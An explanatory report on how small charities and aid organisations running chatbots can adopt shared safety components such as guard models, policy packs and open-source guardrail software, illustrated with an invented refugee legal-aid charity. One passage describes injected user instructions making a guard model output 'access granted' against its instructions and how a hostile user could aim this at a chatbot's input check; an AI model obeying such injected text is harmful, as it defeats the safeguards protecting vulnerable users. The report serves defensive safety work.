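# Supplying shared safety components to small organisations that run AI chatbots

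## Small organisations that run chatbots, and the safety work this takes

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech, usually on a website or in a messaging app such as WhatsApp. Aid agencies, local charities, clinics and small firms use chatbots to answer questions about food aid, asylum papers, appointments and benefits. Older chatbots send replies that staff wrote in advance. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to compose a reply to each message, so the user is often the first person to read it. This is risky when the user is vulnerable. In 2023, for example, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, Tessa, gave out dieting tips.

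Safeguards against such failures include filters that check messages, written rules about what a chatbot may say, and tools that connect a user with a crisis line. An organisation can build its own safeguards or adopt someone else's. The organisation that offers the chatbot to the public is the deployer, regardless of who built its parts. A shared safety component is a safeguard that a supplier builds once and many deployers use.

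Sharing matters most to low-resource deployers, which are organisations that offer a chatbot to the public and have nobody on staff who can build its safeguards or test whether they work. Budget is a poor guide to which organisations these are. Mobile Pathways, an immigration nonprofit in the United States, runs on about $1 million a year, yet according to *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026), it has cybersecurity testing, expert review and different guardrails for general and case-specific questions. A much larger agency can be a low-resource deployer if it bought a chatbot for one country office and has nobody there to check it.

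### Why they turn to chatbots

Aid organisations began using chatbots in the mid-2010s, mostly in partnership with private companies. *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a report from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), examines how those projects went. Researchers at The Engine Room, a nonprofit, interviewed 11 practitioners and collected five survey replies for the report. The sample is small and consists of people who built or ran chatbots, not people who used them.

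The practitioners described chatbots for booking blood donations, explaining cash assistance, countering Covid-19 rumours and guiding survivors of domestic violence to help. Organisations wanted them mainly to handle the volume of enquiries, and hoped to spare people from "answering the same questions 30 times a day". Interest peaked early in the pandemic, when staff could not reach field sites and requests for help rose. Most of these chatbots worked from keywords, so they could not make up answers, though they might recognise "why?" and fail on "how come?".

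The pressure has grown since then. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had $5.2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025, when it cut its workforce by a third, according to Xinhua's *Severe funding cuts could leave nearly 8.3 mln without vital assistance* (2026). It expects to have 131.2 million people under its mandate by the end of 2026. The wider aid system is also short of money. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, counted 239 million people in need and planned to help 135 million of them, according to its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*. Its 2025 appeal had raised $12 billion, the lowest sum in a decade (UN News, 2025).

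The clearest example of a staff shortage leading an organisation to use AI is a large charity, the International Rescue Committee. Its information service, Signpost, connected people with social workers for personal help, which made a difference but was hard to extend to more people, so the charity tried AI. In early pilots, staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. However, the AI's answers met quality standards only about 75% of the time, so a person had to review them before they went out, and a charity that adopts AI because it is short of staff has nobody to spare for this work.

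*Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, an essay from the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". Austerity explains why organisations want AI better than it explains which ones use it. Lasby and Baker (2026), in *The State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Canadian Nonprofits*, surveyed 963 organisations and found that AI use rose with size, from 68% of those with no paid staff to 99% of those with 100 or more. Staff time, skills and knowledge explained whether an organisation used AI better than money did. Funding cuts give a small organisation a reason to automate but take away the people who would do it carefully.

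### How many there are, and who works there

It is hard to find a count of low-resource organisations that run chatbots, because surveys mostly ask whether staff use AI for anything. Lasby and Baker report that 80% of Canadian nonprofits use AI, which they treat as an upper estimate. Among organisations with 10 to 24 staff, 88% used AI, but only 25% used it to design or deliver programmes. At most a tenth of nonprofits used AI to improve how people interact with a website, the category closest to running a chatbot. There is even less evidence on firms. Lasby and Baker cite a Statistics Canada estimate that 12% of businesses, including nonprofits, used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2025.

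Nonprofits that build their work around AI often seem to start with a chatbot. About two thirds of those surveyed by Fast Forward, which supports technology nonprofits, said they did, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding*. The survey was voluntary and attracted tech-minded groups.

Survey findings on capacity are more consistent. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,729 aid workers, of whom 75% used AI tools daily or weekly and 3% considered themselves experts. Staff of local organisations were the heaviest daily users, but only 13% of them reported an AI policy at work, compared with 39% at UN agencies. Because respondents chose to take part, the sample probably over-represents enthusiasts, and the true share of experts may be even lower.

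British charities report much the same. In the 2026 Charity Digital Skills survey, 79% used AI but only 36% of small charities had a policy on it, according to UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026). Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress* reported that almost two in five lacked technical expertise or a digital lead, and that three in ten small charities called their IT support and hardware poor or non-existent. Zoe Amar, who co-wrote the survey report, told Ballam (2026), in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, that 17% of charities had received money from grantmakers for digital costs, down from 30% a year earlier.

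Free software does not automatically close such a gap, because somebody still has to choose a safeguard, connect it and check it. In the survey that Wong and colleagues ran with NTEN, a network for nonprofit technology, 34% of organisations attributed their slow progress with AI largely to staff being too stretched to learn it, while 27% blamed cost.

### Seven tasks

A fictional refugee legal-aid charity, with invented figures, illustrates this work. It has twelve staff, and its messaging assistant answers in English, Farsi and Tigrinya and handles 10,000 messages a month. Most of its users ask about deadlines, documents and interviews. A few are thinking of suicide, live with a violent partner, or owe money to a smuggler who has started making threats.

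A careful deployer in this position does seven things:

1. Define the harms. Staff decide what must not happen: the assistant gives a wrong appeal deadline, say, or answers a suicidal message with a list of forms.
2. Write the rules. They turn each harm into a rule so exact that two people would apply it to the same message in the same way.
3. Filter messages. They install software that checks what users send and what the assistant is about to reply, and that blocks or redirects the dangerous ones.
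4. Test in each language. They send the assistant sample messages, dangerous and harmless, in English, Farsi and Tigrinya, and count the mistakes.
5. Arrange escalation, which means passing a conversation from the chatbot to a person. Somebody has to be on duty, speak the language and know whom to call at three in the morning.
6. Monitor. They read samples of real conversations and record what went wrong.
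7. Repair. They correct the rule, the filter or the assistant's information, then test again.

Being small does not excuse an organisation from safety work. *SAFE AI*, CDAC Network's governance framework for aid organisations, classes any AI that directly affects people's access to assistance, protection or information as highest risk, whatever the organisation's size.

The practitioners in the IFRC study had done some of the work on this list and found it harder than they expected. They recommended keyword triggers that refer a user in immediate danger to further help. Several organisations had tested their chatbots mainly on their own staff, or had asked users for feedback only after launch. Interviewees said monitoring created "double work" because staff had to scan transcripts for people whose needs the chatbot had not met and then follow up with them. One organisation later switched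 from chatbots to forms and surveys. Another saved some time on repetitive questions after extensive testing and integration.

Users also did things nobody had planned for. One organisation built a chatbot to counter Covid-19 misinformation, but many people asked it for food aid, which the organisation could not provide. People used another chatbot to report dangerous situations. A deployer therefore cannot finish its list of harms before launch, and has to keep monitoring the chatbot and updating the rules in response for as long as it runs. Interviewees warned that this later stage is the hardest to fund. Donors pay more readily for the start of a project, and a company that provides free messaging in an emergency may later charge commercial rates.

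Staff at two organisations noticed that people were telling their chatbots more than necessary, and chose simple menus and buttons instead. A chatbot that offers only fixed answers cannot make up a harmful one, and it needs far less filtering and testing. This is probably the right choice for some charities, though it does little to help people whose problem is not among the options.

For a charity that does want free conversation, the seven tasks require people with different skills. Caseworkers can define the harms and arrange escalation better than any outsider, because they know what happens to a client who misses a deadline and which local shelter answers its phone. Connecting a filter takes a software developer. Testing takes someone who can assemble a fair set of sample messages, interpret the results and try to trick the assistant as a hostile user would. The hardest person to find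 may be one who reads Tigrinya, recognises a veiled reference to suicide in it, and has time to mark several hundred messages. A charity with twelve staff may have nobody who can do the technical work, and at most one person who can do the marking.

### Counting mistakes

A safeguard can let a dangerous message through (a missed case) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose 100 of the invented charity's 10,000 monthly messages are dangerous. A filter that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time but miss all 100, so accuracy alone is a useless measure here.

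Researchers often use the F1 score instead. It runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when the filter has few missed cases and few false alarms. To calculate it, they double the number of dangerous messages the filter caught, divide by the sum of that doubled number, the missed cases and the false alarms, and multiply by 100. The table shows the scores of two imaginary filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
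|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 harmless messages | 200 | 20 |
| F1 score on the charity's messages | 42 | 59 |
| F1 score on a test set of 100 dangerous and 100 harmless messages | 88 | 67 |

Filter B has the higher F1 score on the charity's own messages, although it lets through 30 more dangerous messages a month than Filter A. F1 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, whereas a legal-aid charity would consider a missed case worse. But Filter A flags 280 messages a month, about nine a day, and it protects people only if someone among the twelve staff keeps reviewing them.

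In the last row, the ranking of the two filters reverses, although neither filter has changed. Dangerous messages make up half of the test set but only 1% of the charity's traffic. With so few harmless messages in the test, Filter A raises almost no false alarms. A deployer who reads a supplier's F1 score needs to know what mixture of messages produced it.

Small deployers also see too few dangerous messages to measure how well their own safeguards work. Suppose 1,000 of the charity's monthly messages are in Tigrinya and ten of these are dangerous. If the filter misses two of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 3% to 56%. The charity would not learn of the two misses unless someone read all 1,000 messages. Fifty similar charities would together see 500 dangerous messages in Tigrinya every month, which would be enough to measure the filter properly if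 the charities could pool them without exposing the people who wrote them.

### What one supplier could do for everybody

Which of this work can be done once for everyone, and which must each deployer do itself? Most of the practitioners in the IFRC study wanted more coordination between organisations. Two were already making reusable, open-source chatbot templates, and talked about a global template library and an authority that could advise newcomers. Ballam, of the digital agency Torchbox, likewise argues that shared infrastructure would let smaller charities benefit from what larger ones have built.

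However, the same study reports that the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a group of aid organisations led by the World Food Programme, had trouble reusing language models even within a single language, because people spoke different dialects. The Cluster launched a chatbot in Libya in 2020 and later adapted its chatbots for other settings.

Some safety tasks seem easy to sort into those a supplier can share and those each organisation must do itself. Every deployer can run the same filtering software, but no supplier can staff a charity's night rota or know which shelter has a bed. Rules and tests are harder to sort. A general rule about suicide may suit both a legal-aid charity and a clinic, but a general rule about illegal activity may block a refugee's question about how to cross a border safely. The charity that most needs to know whether an English filter also works in Tigrinya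 is the least able to test it.

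## How a packaged safeguard works inside a chatbot

Filtering is the easiest of the charity's seven tasks to obtain ready-made, because a filter works from outside the chatbot. The chatbot's software sends it text, waits for a verdict and acts on it. The simplest filters are word lists, which make crude mistakes. In 1996, a profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from signing up for AOL because of four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Many newer filters are guard models, which are AI models that judge messages to or from a chatbot instead of answering them.

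### One message, step by step

Suppose a woman writes to the invented charity's assistant: "They refused my claim. What is the deadline? After that there is no point in me being here." Her last sentence could be about leaving the country or about suicide.

The software first sends her message to the guard model, which returns a label such as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category of harm or a score from 0 to 1. The developer decides whether the guard model also receives the earlier conversation. Mozilla.ai publishes free software for connecting guard models to chatbots. Its documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guard model from OpenAI, says that the model takes a single piece of text, so the developer has to paste in any context. Without the context, a reply of "yes, tonight" looks harmless whatever the question was. Unusual spelling is another weak point. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the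 model card for a guard model from the French AI company Mistral, lists encoded and transliterated text among the inputs that make the model less reliable. Transliteration is common in Farsi, which people often type in Latin letters.

Next, the chatbot's language model drafts an answer from the woman's message, the conversation so far, the charity's standing instructions and perhaps a passage about appeals from the charity's files. This step fails when the passage is out of date, or when the model makes up a deadline or refuses to answer a question it should have answered.

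The output check receives the draft, preferably with the message it answers, and returns a second label. The check is poorly suited to catching a wrong deadline, which may be the error a legal-aid charity fears most. A polite answer with the wrong date contains nothing violent or hateful, and a guard model has no reliable knowledge of appeal deadlines. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 14 categories of harm, from biological weapons to privacy, and none of them covers bad advice.

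The output check also takes time. If the chatbot displays its answer word by word, the user may read a harmful sentence before the check finishes. OpenAI sometimes accepts this risk with its internal checker. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company may run the checker in parallel to avoid delaying the user, and step in if the checker finds something unsafe.

In the last step, the deployer's software, not the guard model, determines the action. It can block the exchange and show a fixed message, have the language model rewrite the draft, refer the woman to a service such as a crisis line, or escalate the conversation to a caseworker. Blocking would probably be the worst choice here, because she would neither learn her deadline nor get any help. A rewritten draft needs another output check. A referral fails if the crisis line is in another country or has nobody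 who speaks her language, and escalation fails if the alert goes to an inbox that nobody checks over the weekend.

The software also needs a rule for when the guard model returns no usable verdict. Mozilla.ai's connector treats an unreadable verdict as a violation. This is cautious, but if the deployer's software blocks every violation, a technical fault at night could stop the assistant from answering anyone.

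### How many alerts a small team can read

If a guard model returns a score, the deployer sets a threshold above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but raises more false alarms. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) gives software developers a worked example that scores messages entering and leaving the chatbot, and has them calibrate the thresholds with tests.

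For a small charity, the number of alerts matters as much as the number of missed cases. If 50 of its 10,000 monthly messages signal danger, a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would miss 5 dangerous messages and raise 244 alerts, 199 of them false.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 50 × 0.90 | 45 |
| Missed cases | 50 − 45 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,950 × 0.02 | 199 |
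| Share of alerts that are real | 45 ÷ 244 | 18% |
| Review time at five minutes an alert | 244 × 5 minutes | about 20 hours |

Dangerous messages are so rare that more than four in five of the alerts are false, even though the filter looks good. Reviewing the alerts takes one person about half a working week every month. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of real alerts to 31% and cut the review time to about 12 hours a month.

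Published test results are worse than these invented ones. Ovalle and colleagues set eight guard models and general-purpose models to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, and the best caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. At those rates the charity would catch 39 harmful messages, miss 11 and get nearly 500 false alarms. Reviewing all the alerts would take about 45 hours. The charity's false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, since the test includes harmless requests written to be borderline, and most people ask the charity about interviews and documents. The charity can find out only by labelling a sample of its own messages, which Ovalle and colleagues recommend to anyone who sets a threshold.

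### What a separate check adds to safety training

The language model inside a modern chatbot has usually had safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and to answer people in distress with care. This training still leaves some unsafe answers for another check to catch. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight chat model, which anyone can download and run. On a standard test, the model avoided unsafe answers to 99.5% of requests about self-harm. On a harder test that resembles real conversations with many turns, it scored 95% for self-harm intent and 91% for self-harm instructions. Newer models probably do better, but a charity with little money may well run an older or smaller one.

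Safety training also follows the model developer's general rules. Advising someone to contact their country's embassy is sensible if they are a tourist who has lost a passport, but it can be dangerous if they fled that country's government. The charity can include a rule about this in the chatbot's instructions, and a separate check can then test whether the draft reply follows it.

A separate check also produces a signal that other software can use. A well-trained model may answer the woman kindly and give her a crisis line number, but nobody at the charity would know that she had written. If the input check flags her message, a caseworker can call her.

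The second check reduces missed cases more when it fails on different messages from the first. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous messages, and an alert from either is enough. If their errors are independent, both filters miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of dangerous messages, which for the charity would be one every two months. If they miss exactly the same messages, together they still miss 10%, or five a month.

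Real pairs of filters probably fall somewhere between the two, and often closer to the bad end than a supplier would like. Guard models share public training data and may be built from the same base model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its gpt-oss chat models, so a charity whose chatbot runs on gpt-oss should expect both to miss some of the same messages. A veiled reference to suicide in Tigrinya might well get past both. False alarms also add up. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, independently of the other, the charity's monthly total rises from 199 to 394.

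A deployer can instead raise an alert only when both filters agree. If the filters' errors are independent, this cuts false alarms to about four a month, but the pair misses 19% of dangerous messages. OpenAI uses a version of this internally for biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier flags messages that might matter, and a slower reasoning model reviews them. OpenAI tunes the first stage to miss as little as possible, because the second reviews only what the first flags.

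A chatbot with fixed menus and answers needs no second check, because it cannot compose anything harmful. A filter that only raises alerts gives no protection if nobody has time to read them.

### Fixed categories or a written policy

A fixed-category guard model checks for a list of harms that its developer set in training. The developer gathers thousands of examples, labels each one as safe or unsafe, and trains the model to tell them apart. OpenAI points out that the developer never gives such a classifier the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the policy from the examples.

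Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is of this type. According to its developers (Qwen, 2025), it checks both users' messages and chatbots' responses, and returns a risk level and a category. The levels are safe, controversial and unsafe, and a deployer has to decide how to treat "controversial". Ovalle and colleagues found that the model flagged 29% of harmless requests if "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 6% if it counted as safe.

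*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4, Meta's fixed-category model, automatically applies its built-in policy to whatever it receives. A deployer can ignore some of the categories but cannot add any.

A policy-reading guard model applies the written policy sent with each request. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues for this approach because the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform, so no single list of harms is correct. Mistral's policy-reading model, Shieldstral, takes an instruction about context and strictness, a yes-or-no question, and the text to judge. It returns the probability that the answer is yes. The charity could ask whether a draft advises the user to contact the embassy of the country they fled.

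The flexibility of policy-reading models seems to reduce their accuracy somewhat. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris Content Guard, a fixed-category model from their company, Reflection, with other fixed-category models and with policy-reading models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses in English. They gave the policy-reading models the same 14-category policy that Iris had learned in training, and set each model to flag at most 5% of harmless items. The table shows some of the results, with computing given relative to Iris. A token is a word or part of a word.

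| Guard model | Type | Tokens written per check | Computing per check | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Fixed-category | 0 | 1.0 | 79% | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Fixed-category | 12 | 2.8 | 45% | 66% |
| Shieldstral 3B | Policy-reading | 1 | 2.0 | 40% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | Policy-reading | 1,758 | 3.0 | 66% | 35% |
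| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | Policy-reading | 146 | 1.5 | 41% | 26% |

Iris had an advantage on this test because its developer also wrote the policy and built the test. Qwen3Guard, which did not receive the policy, did about as poorly as Shieldstral. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris and Shieldstral scored about the same, with average F1 scores of about 82. The test therefore suggests that a model trained for one particular policy can beat models that were not trained on it, but it does not prove that fixed-category models are better in general.

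For a deployer who works in English and whose rules match the 14 categories, Iris is probably the better and cheaper choice. It does not help with the embassy rule, and it may not help much with the woman's message either, even though self-harm is one of its categories. At the 5% limit, it caught 75% of harmful requests about self-harm, compared with 69% for the best other model. But the woman has not asked for anything harmful, and a model trained to detect requests a chatbot should refuse may not detect that a person needs help.

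### Inside gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, with open weights and a licence that allows anyone to use and modify it. OpenAI had developed the approach for its own products in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

The model receives a policy and the content to classify. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an online guide to the model, recommends a policy with a fixed layout: instructions, definitions, what violates the policy, what is safe, and four to six short labelled examples. It advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

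The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict. A developer can read the reasoning to find out why a verdict was wrong, then edit the policy without retraining the model. For instance, if the model wrongly flags a reply that warns a client against contacting the embassy, the charity can add that reply to the policy as a safe example.

The model's reasoning is useful for debugging, but it does not reliably show why the model made a decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. OpenAI also says in its model card that the reasoning is meant for developers and safety staff and should not be shown to ordinary users.

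In its own hardest test, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The 120b version scored 46.3% and the 20b version 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the gpt-oss models they came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The extra training clearly helped, but both versions still made at least one mistake on more than half of the items.

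Both versions did better on easier public tests. Both had an F1 score of 82.9 on a moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022, and of 79 to 80 on ToxicChat, a set of messages from users of an open-source chatbot. OpenAI also tested the model in 14 languages, but only on exam questions in ordinary chat, which does not measure how well it applies a policy in those languages.

Scores like these depend heavily on the policy. OpenAI used its own policies for the 2022 set. When Ovalle and colleagues tested the 20b version on the same set with their 14-category policy, its F1 score was 72.0. The score rose to 83.1 after they removed the items whose original labels conflicted with their policy. A supplier's F1 score therefore does little to predict how well the model will work with a charity's own rules.

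False alarms vary just as much. In Mozilla.ai's measurements, *gpt-oss-safeguard* flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in one test set and 44% in another, both designed to catch overcautious models. The software returns a verdict of safe or violation but no score, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust. A score can be derived from the model's probabilities, but Ovalle and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1. Raising the threshold to remove false alarms therefore discards many real cases too.

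Users' messages can also contain instructions aimed at the guard model. OpenAI tested whether user messages could make the model say "access granted" against its instructions, and the 20b version resisted in only 51% of cases. The test used ordinary chat, so the rate may differ when the model is classifying text. A hostile user could try the same trick on a chatbot's input check, because the check passes their text to the guard model. OpenAI considers this weakness less important than it would be in a chatbot, since people do not talk to the guard model directly.

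The safeguard's computing goes mostly to reasoning. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the 20b version generated an average of 1,758 tokens before each verdict at its highest effort setting. At low effort it generated 146, but the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 66% to 41%, though differences in the software may explain part of the drop. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of all computing.

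The larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. TechInformed reported that the 20b version needs a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Two checks on each of the charity's 10,000 messages would produce about 35 million tokens a month at the highest setting. The delay may be a bigger problem for the charity than the computing, because users have to wait for both checks unless the software runs them in parallel with the answer.

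OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It recommends policy reading when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when explanations matter more than speed, or when the developer has too few examples to train on. The charity has too few examples, since at 50 dangerous messages a month it would need more than 16 years to collect 10,000.

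### Rules with exceptions

A charity's rules tend to have exceptions. For example, a rule might say that the assistant must not explain how to evade border controls unless the user is in immediate danger and asks where to find safety. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply such policies. They wrote 1,000 conversations, paired each with policies at three levels of difficulty, and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke and no others. First-level policies had about 16 independent rules. Second-level policies added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. Third-level policies had a similar structure but used invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data.

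gpt-oss-safeguard-120b correctly named the full set of broken rules in 39% of cases when the rules were independent, but in 2% when they had exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general-purpose model, fell from 54% to 35%. Naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to raise an alert, so the 2% figure does not mean that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b would miss 98% of dangerous messages.

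The typical mistakes are still worrying for a chatbot that serves refugees. Models matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker was denying the statement. They also applied an exception because of one phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A user who writes "the smuggler told me to lie in the interview" could set off a rule against false statements.

Having the model judge one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached, is a partial remedy. When Zhang and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, its exact matches at the second level rose from 2% to 42%. Mistral likewise advises users of Shieldstral to ask about one policy per request. This approach requires more requests. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* ran Shieldstral ten times on each post to cover ten kinds of harm. Someone who knows the charity's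 work also has to work out in advance which exceptions belong to which rule.

### Newer guard models

OpenAI appears to have released no successor to gpt-oss-safeguard by early December 2026, and Ovalle and colleagues were still using it for comparison in November. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published its newest safety classifier, which is trained to detect only images of child sexual abuse and so is of no use to a text-only chatbot. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the classifier is free for approved organisations, which must be able to review what it flags and report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

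Other developers have made policy-reading models smaller and faster by leaving out the written reasoning. Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, compared with 21 billion for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, and gives its verdict in a single token. In Mistral's own tests, it beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on four of five sets of user messages and lost on four of six sets of responses. In October, the company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, which reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat. These models suit a chatbot whose users are waiting for a reply, but a charity using Shieldstral gets only a number, with no explanation of why it flagged a message.

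### Ready-made policies

Every policy-reading guard model needs a policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because this takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. The resulting policies can leave gaps in protection or block too much. A policy pack is a set of ready-made policies that a deployer can give to such a model. OpenAI published one for services with teenage users on 24 March 2026.

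The pack covers six subjects:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Each policy is a text that a developer can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model, to filter messages as they arrive or analyse them later. Two outside organisations, everyone.ai and Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that works on children and media, helped OpenAI decide what the policies should cover, how to structure them and how to treat borderline cases. OpenAI released the pack through ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open safety tools, so that others can adapt and extend it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that developers had often been starting from scratch, and that the policies set "a meaningful safety floor".

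The pack gives a small deployer specialist advice that it needs but could not pay for. It is also easy to share because it is only text. But OpenAI's announcement gives no missed-case or false-alarm rates for the policies, so a deployer has to trust their quality or test them itself.

OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they do not guarantee teen safety. They leave out some of what is in its internal policies, and OpenAI urges developers to adapt them and combine them with monitoring, user controls and careful product design. Developers can also translate the policies, though each translation needs its own tests. Everyone.ai has written an extra policy on young people relying too much on a chatbot, a risk outside the six subjects.

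If the legal-aid charity has clients aged 16 and 17, it could adopt the pack in an afternoon, but most of the pack would rarely apply to questions about asylum interviews. Its six subjects don't include suicide, violence at home or threats from a smuggler, so the charity would have to write those policies itself, with examples from its caseworkers.

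## Downloads, hosted services and shared platforms

Suppliers offer safety components in three main forms: files that the deployer downloads and runs, a hosted service that the deployer's software calls over the internet, and a platform on which the deployer builds its whole chatbot. OpenAI's policy pack is only text, so a charity can copy and keep it. A guard model must run on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can usually read the messages that pass through the model.

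| | Download | Hosted service | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the hardware | The deployer, which may rent it | The supplier | The supplier |
| Who can see the messages | The deployer | The deployer and the supplier | The deployer, the supplier and often the supplier's own suppliers |
| Who can change the component | The deployer | The supplier, though the deployer may control some settings | The supplier, though the deployer writes its own instructions and information |
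| Skill the deployer needs | A developer, and someone to look after a server | A developer to connect the service | Staff who can describe the chatbot's job and check its answers |

A deployer can combine these forms. For instance, the refugee legal-aid charity could build its assistant on a platform and look up crisis lines through a separate service.

### Files the deployer runs itself

ROOST, the nonprofit through which OpenAI released its policy pack, specialises in downloads. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, according to François's *Launching ROOST*. ROOST (2025) names Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox among its founding partners, along with charitable foundations. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* argues that large companies each solve the same safety problems alone, while small platforms can neither afford commercial tools nor build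 their own.

According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), ROOST took over existing software, revived abandoned projects and wrote some tools from scratch. Discord donated Osprey, which helps staff investigate incidents and find coordinated abuse. ROOST acquired Coop from a company called Cove. Coop shows flagged content to a reviewer and records the decision.

These tools mainly suit services whose users post to each other, and much of the work concerns child sexual abuse. A charity whose assistant talks to one person at a time has little use for Osprey. Coop is closer to what it needs, since a caseworker also has to see each alert with the surrounding conversation. But Coop's built-in reports go to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whereas the charity's alerts have to reach whoever is on duty.

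Free software still costs money to run. One organisation that runs Coop on its own servers estimated that this had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, but it serves tens of millions of users and had been spending a lot. A charity that has never paid for safety software saves nothing, and it needs someone to install Coop, update it and restart it when it fails. ROOST simplified installation for version 1.0 and offers help through an online chat server and regular public meetings.

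The ROOST Model Community brings together users and developers of open guard models. At its first hackathon, in December 2025, 75 people from companies, universities and nonprofits spent a day trying the models out. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that one project tested how models handled policies or prompts in languages other than English, particularly in aid work. They concluded that no single model suits every setting, so organisations need help adapting models to their own communities. They also reported over 40,000 monthly downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard, though a download count does not show how many organisations use a model, or how many of them are charities.

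Guard models have different input and output formats, so a developer who wants to compare several has to write new code for each one. Mozilla.ai's free software, any-guardrail, removes most of this work. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that the developer names a guard model and supplies the text, and the software prepares the text, runs the model and returns the result in a standard form. The developer can try another model by changing the name.

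The software also checks for more than harmful content. *Taxonomy*, part of its documentation, lists nine kinds of check, including checks for personal data, off-topic answers and attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. Another compares an answer with the documents it should be based on. This could catch an appeal deadline that the language model made up, which an ordinary guard model would probably miss. It would not catch a deadline that is wrong in the charity's own files.

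The models are not interchangeable, even though they share an interface. Some return only a verdict and others a score, and a threshold that works for one model may be far too strict for the next, so the charity has to repeat its tests every time it switches. Mozilla.ai also acknowledges that many open guard models come from research projects that did not focus on efficiency. One of the biggest complaints it hears is that guard models work poorly in a company's own setting, because the harm categories do not match or users write differently from the training examples. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai used the software to test three guard models on aid scenarios, with policies in English and Farsi.

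According to Mozilla.ai's *Quick Start*, installation takes one command and requires a recent version of the programming language Python. A developer could probably get a first model running in an afternoon, but a charity without a developer cannot get started.

Some guard models are available both as downloads and as hosted services. 0DIN's *any-guardrail Integration* shows that a developer can run the company's SusFactor model locally or call it on 0DIN's servers, and can switch between the two by changing one setting. A charity could therefore start with the hosted version and move to the local one later if it finds someone to maintain it.

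### Services that one team runs for many

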